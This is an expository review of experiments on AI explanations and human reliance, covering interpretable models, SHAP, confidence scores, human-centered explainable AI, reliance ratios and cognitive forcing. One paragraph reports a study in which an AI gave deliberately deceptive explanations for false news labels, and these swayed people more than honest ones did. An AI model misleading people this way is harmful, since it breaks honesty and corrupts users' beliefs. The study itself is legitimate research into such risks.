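Between 2018 and 2021, several experiments tested explanations more strictly, and the results disappointed many researchers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear formula to predict apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York, a model that needs no post-hoc explanation. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula and its predictions, others saw only the predictions, and a third group had no model. All participants with the model saw the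 same apartments and the same predicted prices.

In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people practiced on 10 apartments and then worked through 12 new ones. For each new apartment, participants who had a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula had the best mental model of it, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature black box, and their price estimates were not meaningfully better. People with a model did better on ordinary apartments than people without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model.

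The last two apartments were chosen because the formula would misprice them. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 figure that caused it was on their screens.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, and got the same result. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before learning that there was a model, and this time seeing the formula didn't make them worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this with 800 more people, some of whom saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual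 combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't see the warning, but it made no significant difference if they did.

These results are hard to blame on unfaithful explanations, because the formula participants saw was the model itself. The results also don't justify hiding formulas from everyone. The researchers designed their traps by noticing how much the formula added to the price for each bathroom, the kind of inspection Rudin wants developers to do. The participants, laypeople pricing a dozen apartments, didn't inspect it that way.

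Trained people can miss such faults too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked 11 data scientists to explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used charts from a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP charts for a black-box model. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had replaced the ages of one in ten high earners with the average, 38, as programmers sometimes do with missing ages. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38.

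Only four of the 11 noticed anything strange about it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average the data scientists caught 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any expression of doubt. The data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they rated it just as ready for use. The results show that experts can use an explanation to dismiss a justified suspicion. They don't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding problems, because everyone in both studies had charts.

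### Predicting the AI and making the decision

Researchers often use guessing a model's prediction as a proxy task because it is cheap to run and measures understanding directly. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this task produces the same results as having people make the real decision.

Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers for half of the meals by showing four similar plates with known fat content, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake, for example when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

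In one experiment, 183 people saw the correct fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no AI help.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation** | 62% | 38% |
| **Predicting the AI: correct predictions** | 64% | 64% |
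| **Real decision: preferred this explanation** | 37% | 63% |
| **Real decision: correct when the AI was right** | 78% | 81% |
| **Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong** | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. A designer who had run only the cheaper experiment would have wrongly concluded that users making the real decision prefer similar plates and do equally well with either explanation. Ratings from the real decision were also misleading, because most people preferred and trusted the list of ingredients but were much better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates.

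Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

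Explanations helped overall in this study. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who had only the AI's answers and 46% for people with no AI. The AI alone would have scored 75%. The evidence for the six-point gain from explanations is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because only 19 people saw the AI's answers without explanations and the test seems to have treated each person's 24 judgments as independent.

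### Explanations against a confidence score

Many models can also output a confidence score, which is much simpler than an explanation. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared the two. Participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then saw the AI's information and chose between their own prediction and the AI's. They earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

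In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. When confidence was above 80%, these participants chose the AI's prediction much more often than the others did. When it was lower, they chose the prediction about as often as the others or less. Participants who didn't see the AI's confidence relied on it about the same amount whether its confidence was close to 100% or close to chance.

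The score therefore helped people rely on the AI more appropriately, but it did not make their final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The cases that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too, so participants who sensibly distrusted the AI when its confidence was low had no better answer to give.

In the second experiment, people saw a SHAP chart instead of the score. The researchers hoped people would recognize a doubtful prediction because no feature would stand out in its chart. But people relied on the AI equally whatever its confidence, as if they had seen no chart, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the charts, and each comparison group also had nine, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

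### One hundred cases

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also reexamined an earlier experiment in which explanations had seemed to help people detect fake hotel reviews. The explanations had made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Accuracy rose because the AI was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right only 51%.

Suppose a doctor has to make 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. Working alone, she would get 80 right, and so would the AI. She first makes the diagnoses with the AI's advice but no explanations, then diagnoses 100 similar cases with both advice and persuasive explanations.

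| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows right advice (80 cases)** | 72 | 76 |
| **Follows wrong advice (20 cases)** | 8 | 12 |
| **Agrees with the AI** | 80 | 88 |
| **Correct diagnoses** | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 8 = 84 |

With the explanations, the doctor agrees with the AI eight more times, but her accuracy doesn't change because she makes four fewer errors of underreliance and four more of overreliance. Researchers who measured only agreement or trust would consider the explanations a success.

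Complementary performance means a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The doctor achieves it here, with 84 correct diagnoses against 80, but she does just as well without the explanations.

Now suppose the AI's accuracy changes but the doctor's habits stay the same. Without explanations, she accepts 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice. With explanations, she accepts 95% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice.

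| Correct out of 100, on average | AI alone | Doctor and AI, without explanations | Doctor and AI, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker AI** | 70 | 81 | 78.5 |
| **AI as good as the doctor** | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| **Stronger AI** | 90 | 87 | 89.5 |

The same explanations do harm with the weaker AI and seem helpful with the stronger one. But a doctor using the stronger AI would do best by copying every answer. So in an experiment with a very accurate AI, any explanation that makes people more compliant can seem helpful.

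Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in all eight earlier experiments on AI explanations, the explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone. So for their own experiments, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. The experiments involved 1,626 people recruited online, who earned more for better answers.

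Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, either LIME or one of the researchers highlighted the words or phrases that favored the AI's answer. For the law school questions, the explanation was a short written argument based on a test-preparation book. In some versions, participants also saw an explanation for the second most likely answer.

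On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words supporting its answer were right 88% of the time. On these reviews and the law school questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the doctor's case.

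The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw such explanations did about five percentage points better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to ignore the AI.

Highlighting phrases a researcher had picked by hand worked no better than highlighting phrases picked by LIME. Participants' comments may explain why. Many said they used the highlights, often to skim the review faster, but only about 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

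Comparing explanations with a confidence score is a demanding but fair test, because the score is easy to produce and display. The main limitation is that crowd workers judged short texts that needed no special knowledge. The researchers warned that doctors and other experts might respond differently.

### Pooled results

Analyses that combine many experiments also find no clear benefit from adding explanations to an AI's predictions. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with an explained AI than without any AI, but no better than with an AI that gave only its predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better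 alone. Working together tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. These averages are a reason to doubt that explanations help in general, but they cover such varied tasks that particular explanations may still work well.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations can help people decide better comes from two preregistered experiments with professionals, which Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). They objected that earlier experiments had used laypeople or artificial tasks, or had not isolated the effect of the explanation.

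In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects such as missing parts. They all had a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's score for how likely the inspected product was to be faultless. Some workers saw only the score, as with the usual black-box AI, while the others also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

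The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on faulty items and their accuracy on faultless ones. It prevents someone from scoring well by approving everything when defects are rare.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
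| **Right predictions followed** | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| **Wrong predictions overruled** | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in accuracy are statistically significant, and neither group took longer with heatmaps. The factory workers accepted more correct predictions and rejected more wrong ones, which is what designers of explanations hope for.

The radiologists showed a more familiar pattern. Like the doctor in the example with the stronger AI, they followed more of the AI's correct predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones. Their decisions improved overall because the AI was usually right and they had been rejecting more than a quarter of its correct predictions.

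The radiologists were experts too, so expertise alone can't explain the workers' success. How easily people could check the AI probably mattered more. A worker who sees a red patch on a circuit board can compare that spot with the reference picture and see in a second or two whether a part is missing. Even without heatmaps, the workers caught 86% of the AI's mistakes. A shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge, even for someone who knows where to look. The apartment formula gave people nothing to check, because it showed how the model had calculated the price but not that the apartment was unusual.

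There was also more room for improvement, because with the score alone, both groups did worse than the AI would have done by itself (95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays). In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only a confidence score already did better than the AI.

With heatmaps, both groups did slightly better than the AI. This may be complementary performance, but neither experiment tested people working without an AI. The heatmaps may also have helped mostly by pointing to the right place, in which case an arrow from a colleague might have worked as well. That possibility would matter much less to Siemens than to researchers who want to know whether people benefited from understanding the AI.

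### Explanations by language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help and noted which features of its responses made them believe it. They then tested these features in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

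This is the same result as in the beer reviews, but with a more fluent explainer. The 2026 experiments by Marusich and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues are broadly consistent with it.

Longer explanations can be more persuasive even when the added text contains no better evidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A 2006 forecasting experiment by Gönül and colleagues had similar results.

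Danry and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's beliefs when an AI is deliberately wrong. In an experiment with 589 people, an AI labeled news headlines as true or false, sometimes incorrectly. Incorrect labels changed people's beliefs more when the AI added a deceptive explanation than when it gave the label alone, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Explanations with invalid logic were less credible, which weakened their effect. This offers limited protection, because a logical explanation can still rest on a made-up fact, and readers who don't already know the fact is false have to look it up.

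## What does human-centered explainable AI study?

Researchers in human-centered explainable AI first ask who needs an explanation, what they need it for and in what setting, then choose a method. A radiologist checking a diagnosis and an engineer looking for a fault may need different explanations of the same output. This approach took shape from about 2018, while experiments were showing how little some popular explanations helped. Many of its founders worked in human-computer interaction.

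*Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) mapped 289 core papers on explanation as a network, using 12,412 papers that cited them. Core papers sit closer together in the network if later papers often cite both. Work on recommender systems, context-aware systems and intelligent agents formed a dense center. The new research on interpretable machine learning lay apart from it and had few links even to older work on expert systems. Researchers in the center usually tested their systems on real users, while those in interpretable machine learning relied mainly on standard datasets. The work of human-computer interaction researchers was also limited, because they had mostly studied explanations of simpler models, such as naive Bayes.

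A citation map can show that two groups rarely build on the same work, but it can't show that either would have produced better explanations if they had. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried to connect the two groups by matching explanations to common errors in human reasoning. For example, a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may look only for evidence that supports it, so an explanation could list the findings that count against it. A doctor who misjudges how common a disease is may need to see its actual frequency. They built a diagnostic tool for intensive care based on these ideas and worked with clinicians on its design.

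Ehsan and Riedl introduced the name in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020). They wanted designers to consider users' values and relationships with the people around them. CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, has hosted workshops on the subject since 2021. The 2024 workshop covered large language models, and topics in 2025 included made-up explanations and audits of AI systems.

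### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Their products included a medical imaging system and tools for managing supply chains. Liao and colleagues treated an explanation as an answer to a question, so before the interviews they listed questions that existing methods could answer. Here are the main types, with invented examples about a loan model:

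| Type of question | Example | A method that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| **How** | How does the model score people in general? | A decision tree that approximates the whole model |
| **Why** | Why did this applicant get a low score? | Feature attribution, such as LIME |
| **Why not** | Why didn't she get a high score? | A contrastive or counterfactual explanation |
| **What if** | What if she earned more? | A chart of how the score changes with income |
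| **How to be that** | What would have to change for her to get the loan? | A counterfactual explanation |
| **How to still be this** | How far could an approved applicant's income fall before the bank refused the loan? | A rule that guarantees the same output within stated limits |

Three more types covered the training data, the output and the system's performance.

The designers first recalled what their users had asked, then went through cards showing these types of question. The transcripts contained 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the list. Another 22 were too specific to one product, such as a request for an article summary. Liao and colleagues used the remaining 24 to add new questions to the bank, such as how the system would change over time, what a term meant and how other people had found the system.

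Designers often ranked "why" questions at the top and said users asked them mostly after a surprising result. The designers thought users wanted reasons they could act on. For example, a supply-chain manager can do nothing about weather that will delay a delivery, but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. One designer complained that LIME could attribute an item's poor sales forecast to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better.

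"What if" and "how to be" questions ranked lower, and users asked only three of them. This is surprising given how much attention counterfactuals had received, but users may not have known to ask because few commercial products offered them. Several designers could think of uses for counterfactuals once they saw the cards.

The interviews recorded what designers at one company believed about users, and those beliefs could be wrong. The designers repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users couldn't act on them, yet in the experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, published the same year, such scores helped people decide when to rely on the AI. The question bank is more useful as a checklist for finding out what a product's users want to know than as a ranking of what helps them. Liao, Pribić and colleagues used it this way in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*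 (2021). They based the choice of explanation method, the design and the evaluation on users' questions, and demonstrated the process on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

### What colleagues did with the advice

Researchers also began to study users' wish to know about other users. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues use the term social transparency for showing who used the AI's advice before, what they did with it, when and why. At Duke, for example, such a display might have told a doctor how colleagues had responded to earlier sepsis alerts and what they had found.

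Ehsan and colleagues designed a mock-up of an AI pricing tool in workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. They then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems, only eight of whom worked in sales. Each participant played a salesperson offering software to a client. The tool recommended a price of $100 and listed the factors behind it, such as the product's cost and the seller's quota. Participants chose a price and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

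The screen then showed how many colleagues had sold at the recommended price, along with records of three earlier decisions. In one, a director had sold below cost to keep a customer during the pandemic. Participants could now change their answers:

| | With the AI's explanation only | After seeing colleagues' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Average price** | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| **Standard deviation of prices** | $57.20 | $15.80 |
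| **Average confidence** | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. Participants said the records contained information the AI could not have, such as how much the company valued a long relationship with a client.

But the scenario had no correct price, so we can't tell from these figures whether anyone decided better. Ehsan and colleagues also note that they did not design the study to measure effects. Participants' prices became much more alike, which a few extreme first answers may partly explain, but people may also have copied their colleagues. One participant took the director's discount as permission to offer one too. Another, who worked in cybersecurity, said that having "at least one other person doing something similar" made a decision safe because it spread the blame. This participant also worried that some employers would use the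 records to watch their staff.

A record of colleagues' earlier decisions and what happened afterward can still be valuable evidence about an AI. But people may follow the majority or the most senior colleague without checking whether the cases are alike. To distinguish people who use the evidence from those who simply defer to colleagues, researchers would have to include cases in which the colleagues had been wrong.

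### What birdwatchers wanted

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) studied Merlin, an AI-based phone app already in everyday use that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They interviewed 20 users, who ranged from beginners to ornithologists and included both people who worked with AI and people who knew nothing about it.

A questionnaire can easily overstate demand for explanations. On one based on the question bank, participants were curious about almost everything, but when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find the answers, about half said they would make little. One said, "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way." Another preferred not to know how the app worked, so as not to "ruin the mystique."

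Participants were more interested in information that would help them use the app. Eight wanted to know how confident it was. One wanted it to mark which part of a recording contained which bird, because several birds often sing at once. Some had already run their own experiments, such as imitating birds or removing the location from a photo to see whether the answer changed.

Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they made mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for one correct identification and two mistakes:

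- a heatmap of the important areas of the photo
- similar photos from the training data
- a list of features, such as "long beak," with a number for each
- prototypes, which match parts of the photo to parts of known birds, much as Rudin's bird classifier does

Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as a favorite, often because birders teach each other this way. Opinions of heatmaps were the most divided, and a common complaint was that they were "just highlighting the bird." Even prototypes needed an expert's help, since some matched the birds' feet, which rarely distinguish species.

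Fourteen participants wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, twice as many as mentioned deciding when to trust the app. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations helped novices learn to tell bird species apart, although the task was an easy choice between two species. Other participants wanted to know how to take photos that made the bird easier for the app to identify. One already chose side views and brightened dark pictures for this reason.

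Participants didn't have to identify birds using these explanations, so the study can't show which kind works best. Two participants worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach people the mistake. Another, who knew the research, said that showing similar photos would be "cheating interpretability" unless the app worked by grouping similar photos. The same doubt applies to prototypes, the participants' favorite, which appealed to them because they resembled human reasoning. Merlin may not identify birds the way a birder does.

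### Is opening the black box the wrong aim?

In 2023, a relative in high school asked Upol Ehsan whether he could use ChatGPT for homework. Ehsan tested it by asking it to summarize a paper he had co-written. The summary named the wrong authors and gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two. Ehsan almost missed the extra dimension and had no way to find out why the model had added it.

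In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl use this story to argue that opening the black box is the wrong aim for most users of large language models. Companies usually keep the model on their own servers, where users can't inspect it. Users can download and inspect some models, but most couldn't make sense of the numbers inside. *Usable XAI* (2024) likewise considers complete transparency of large language models increasingly unfeasible in the near future.

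Ehsan and Riedl propose judging an explanation by whether it is actionable, meaning that it helps the user do something, such as contest a decision or recognize when not to use the system. They suggest three approaches that don't require looking inside the model, including social transparency and breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. For example, a student checking a model's summary of a paper could ask who wrote the paper and where it appeared, and become suspicious of the whole summary if those answers were wrong. Ehsan and Riedl report that such questions have helped people judge whether to trust an answer.

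The last approach is to reveal a system's "seams," the places where its designers' assumptions don't match its actual use. This is like mapping the spots in a home where the WiFi doesn't reach. A hospital in South Asia, for example, might want to know that a model was trained only on data from North American patients. In one study, 43 AI users imagined how a system could fail, worked out what might cause the failure, and chose which of these weaknesses to show users.

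One objection is that an explanation can be actionable but false. Ehsan and Riedl write that explanations produced without access to the model can still contain actionable information. They include rationales, which describe a system's behavior the way a person might, among these explanations. Suppose a bird app's explanation cites the stripe above a wren's eye, but the app actually identified the bird from the background. The user can act on the explanation by photographing the next bird's head more closely, but this won't help.

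The objection is weaker against statements about how a system behaves. "This app often confuses wrens in poor light" can be true and useful even if nobody knows the cause, and a developer can check it by testing the app on photos of wrens. Checking a statement about why the app gave a particular answer requires comparing it with what the model computed. Most users can't do that, so they depend on researchers who look inside the model or test how it responds to changes. The two kinds of research therefore depend on each other more than the argument against opening the black box suggests.

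### Stated wishes and tested benefits

The most common evidence in this line of work is what people say they want or expect to do. Past research gives good reasons to be cautious about such evidence. Physicians asked for explanations in 1981, but later experiments gave only modest evidence that explanations improved diagnoses. In the experiment with photographs of meals, most people making the real decision preferred the explanation that was less helpful for catching the AI's mistakes.

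Interviews are still useful for finding out what to test. An experiment that compares a heatmap with a SHAP chart can't reveal that a birdwatcher would rather know how to take a better photo, or that a salesperson needs to know about a client's budget. But a request for information doesn't prove that providing it would help. Different groups also want different things. IBM's designers, for example, saw little use in the confidence scores that many Merlin users asked for.

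Recent reviews suggest that the field has been better at showing that people's needs differ than at agreeing on what explanations should achieve. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey on language models, defines explainable AI relative to an audience and notes that its purpose varies between disciplines and settings. The definitions collected in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) differ on a more basic point. In one, explanations should help users calibrate their trust, which includes distrusting a bad system, while in another they should lead people to trust the AI's decisions.

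New studies still rely on interviews and similar methods. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) studied how people responded to explanations of loan decisions and concluded that technical details were not enough without the social and economic context. This is plausible, but to find out whether the added context helps, researchers would have to give it to only some applicants, then compare how well the two groups spot errors in the decisions about their loans and how they fare when they reapply.

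## How can decision support reduce misplaced reliance?

An explanation can give people what they asked for and still lead them to follow bad advice, so designers need an aim other than satisfaction or trust. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) proposed appropriate reliance. They distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation when its critical assumptions don't hold, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that could do the job. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused their automated navigation system. They didn't intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

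AI researchers adopted this aim slowly. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) found that earlier researchers had mostly tried to get people to follow as much AI advice as possible, under names such as trust, acceptance and compliance. A person who follows all of an AI's advice repeats all of its mistakes and can never do better than the AI. Maximizing reliance still makes sense if the advice is always right, or if a seller wants customers to buy.

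### Two ratios

To avoid giving the AI credit for answers people already had, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before the advice as well as after it. They count only the cases in which the AI contradicts the first answer, and calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

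Here is an invented example in which a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses:

| First diagnosis | AI's advice | Cases | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | 60 | 60 |
| **Wrong** | Right | 20 | 12 |
| **Right** | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6, and her relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7. She followed correct advice in 72 of 80 cases, which looks much better, but she already had the right answer in 60 of those 72. She ends up with 79 correct diagnoses, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the AI.

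If an explanation makes the doctor more willing to change her mind, she might switch to right advice 16 times out of 20 but keep only 5 of her 10 right answers when the AI is wrong. The ratios become 0.8 and 0.5, and her total rises to 81. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. A total of 81 meets that definition and 79 does not, but only the ratios show that she now gives up half her right answers when the AI is wrong.

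In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and for about half of them, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. The AI was wrong about half of the 16 reviews each person read. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with highlighting and 29.6% without it (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Average trust ratings were almost the same in both groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in behavior.

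Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people weren't simply following the AI more often, because their self-reliance didn't fall significantly. They may be right, but self-reliance did fall a little, and the experiment could have missed a real drop of a few points. The final answers were 56.3% correct with highlighting and 53.9% without it, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

In other experiments, explanations seem simply to have persuaded people to follow the AI's advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only important features, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8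 in another. When the advice was wrong, there was no detectable difference in how often people overrode it (40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them). The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that such results occur because an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person must solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the path, the person can see whether it crosses a wall.

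The same kind of explanation can let a reader verify an AI's answer to one question but not to another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trustworthy source, the reader can see that the answer is right. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

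Even a poor AI can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations always show whether the AI is right, the person can accept its correct answers and classify the other images alone. Their combined accuracy is 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%, or 82%.

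Fok and Weld also compared 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where people could verify the answer from the explanation, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores also worked without explanations. The pattern is clear, but five cases are few, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. The later experiment at Siemens fits their account, since workers could easily check the marked spots.

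On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A person can check a path through a maze just as easily even if the explanation misdescribes how the AI found it. Faithfulness still matters to someone looking for faults in the model, as in the wolf and husky test.

The theory suggests that explanations will be of limited help in many of the uses that prompted explanation research. For example, no explanation lets a judge verify today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year. At best, an explanation may reveal an obvious flaw, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Even then, the diagnosis may happen to be correct, so the doctor still has to diagnose the patient from scratch.

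### Is checking worth the effort?

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, some people will just accept the AI's answer.

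They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half the participants also saw the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. On small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and seemed to make people more accurate.

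The later studies separately varied the effort of checking the AI and the reward for a correct answer. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace, they overrelied more than with a drawn path and about as much as with no explanation. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people overrelied less on mazes that paid 50 cents for a correct answer than on those that paid one cent. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

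These results are good evidence that overreliance is not inevitable. They also suggest why explanations so often failed in other experiments, where reading an argument about a law school question could take as much effort as answering it.

But the maze task makes errors unusually easy to see. The researchers paired every wrong answer with a path through a wall, whereas a real AI can give a wrong diagnosis with a plausible explanation. The blue path is an even more favorable case, because a program that can detect when its path crosses a wall could reject that path on its own.

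### Making people think first

Hospitals try to prevent hasty diagnoses with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which make doctors stop and reconsider. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and picked a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

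Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design added a note when the AI was uncertain. In the three cognitive forcing versions, people had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the advice.

| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
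| **Meals where the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in choosing this ingredient from 64% to 48%, but people given cognitive forcing still did far worse on these meals than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The first row of the table shows no real gain in overall accuracy. Since people caught more of the AI's mistakes, they must have lost almost as much accuracy by rejecting or missing its correct suggestions. Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, which is worthwhile only where following wrong advice does more harm than failing to follow correct advice.

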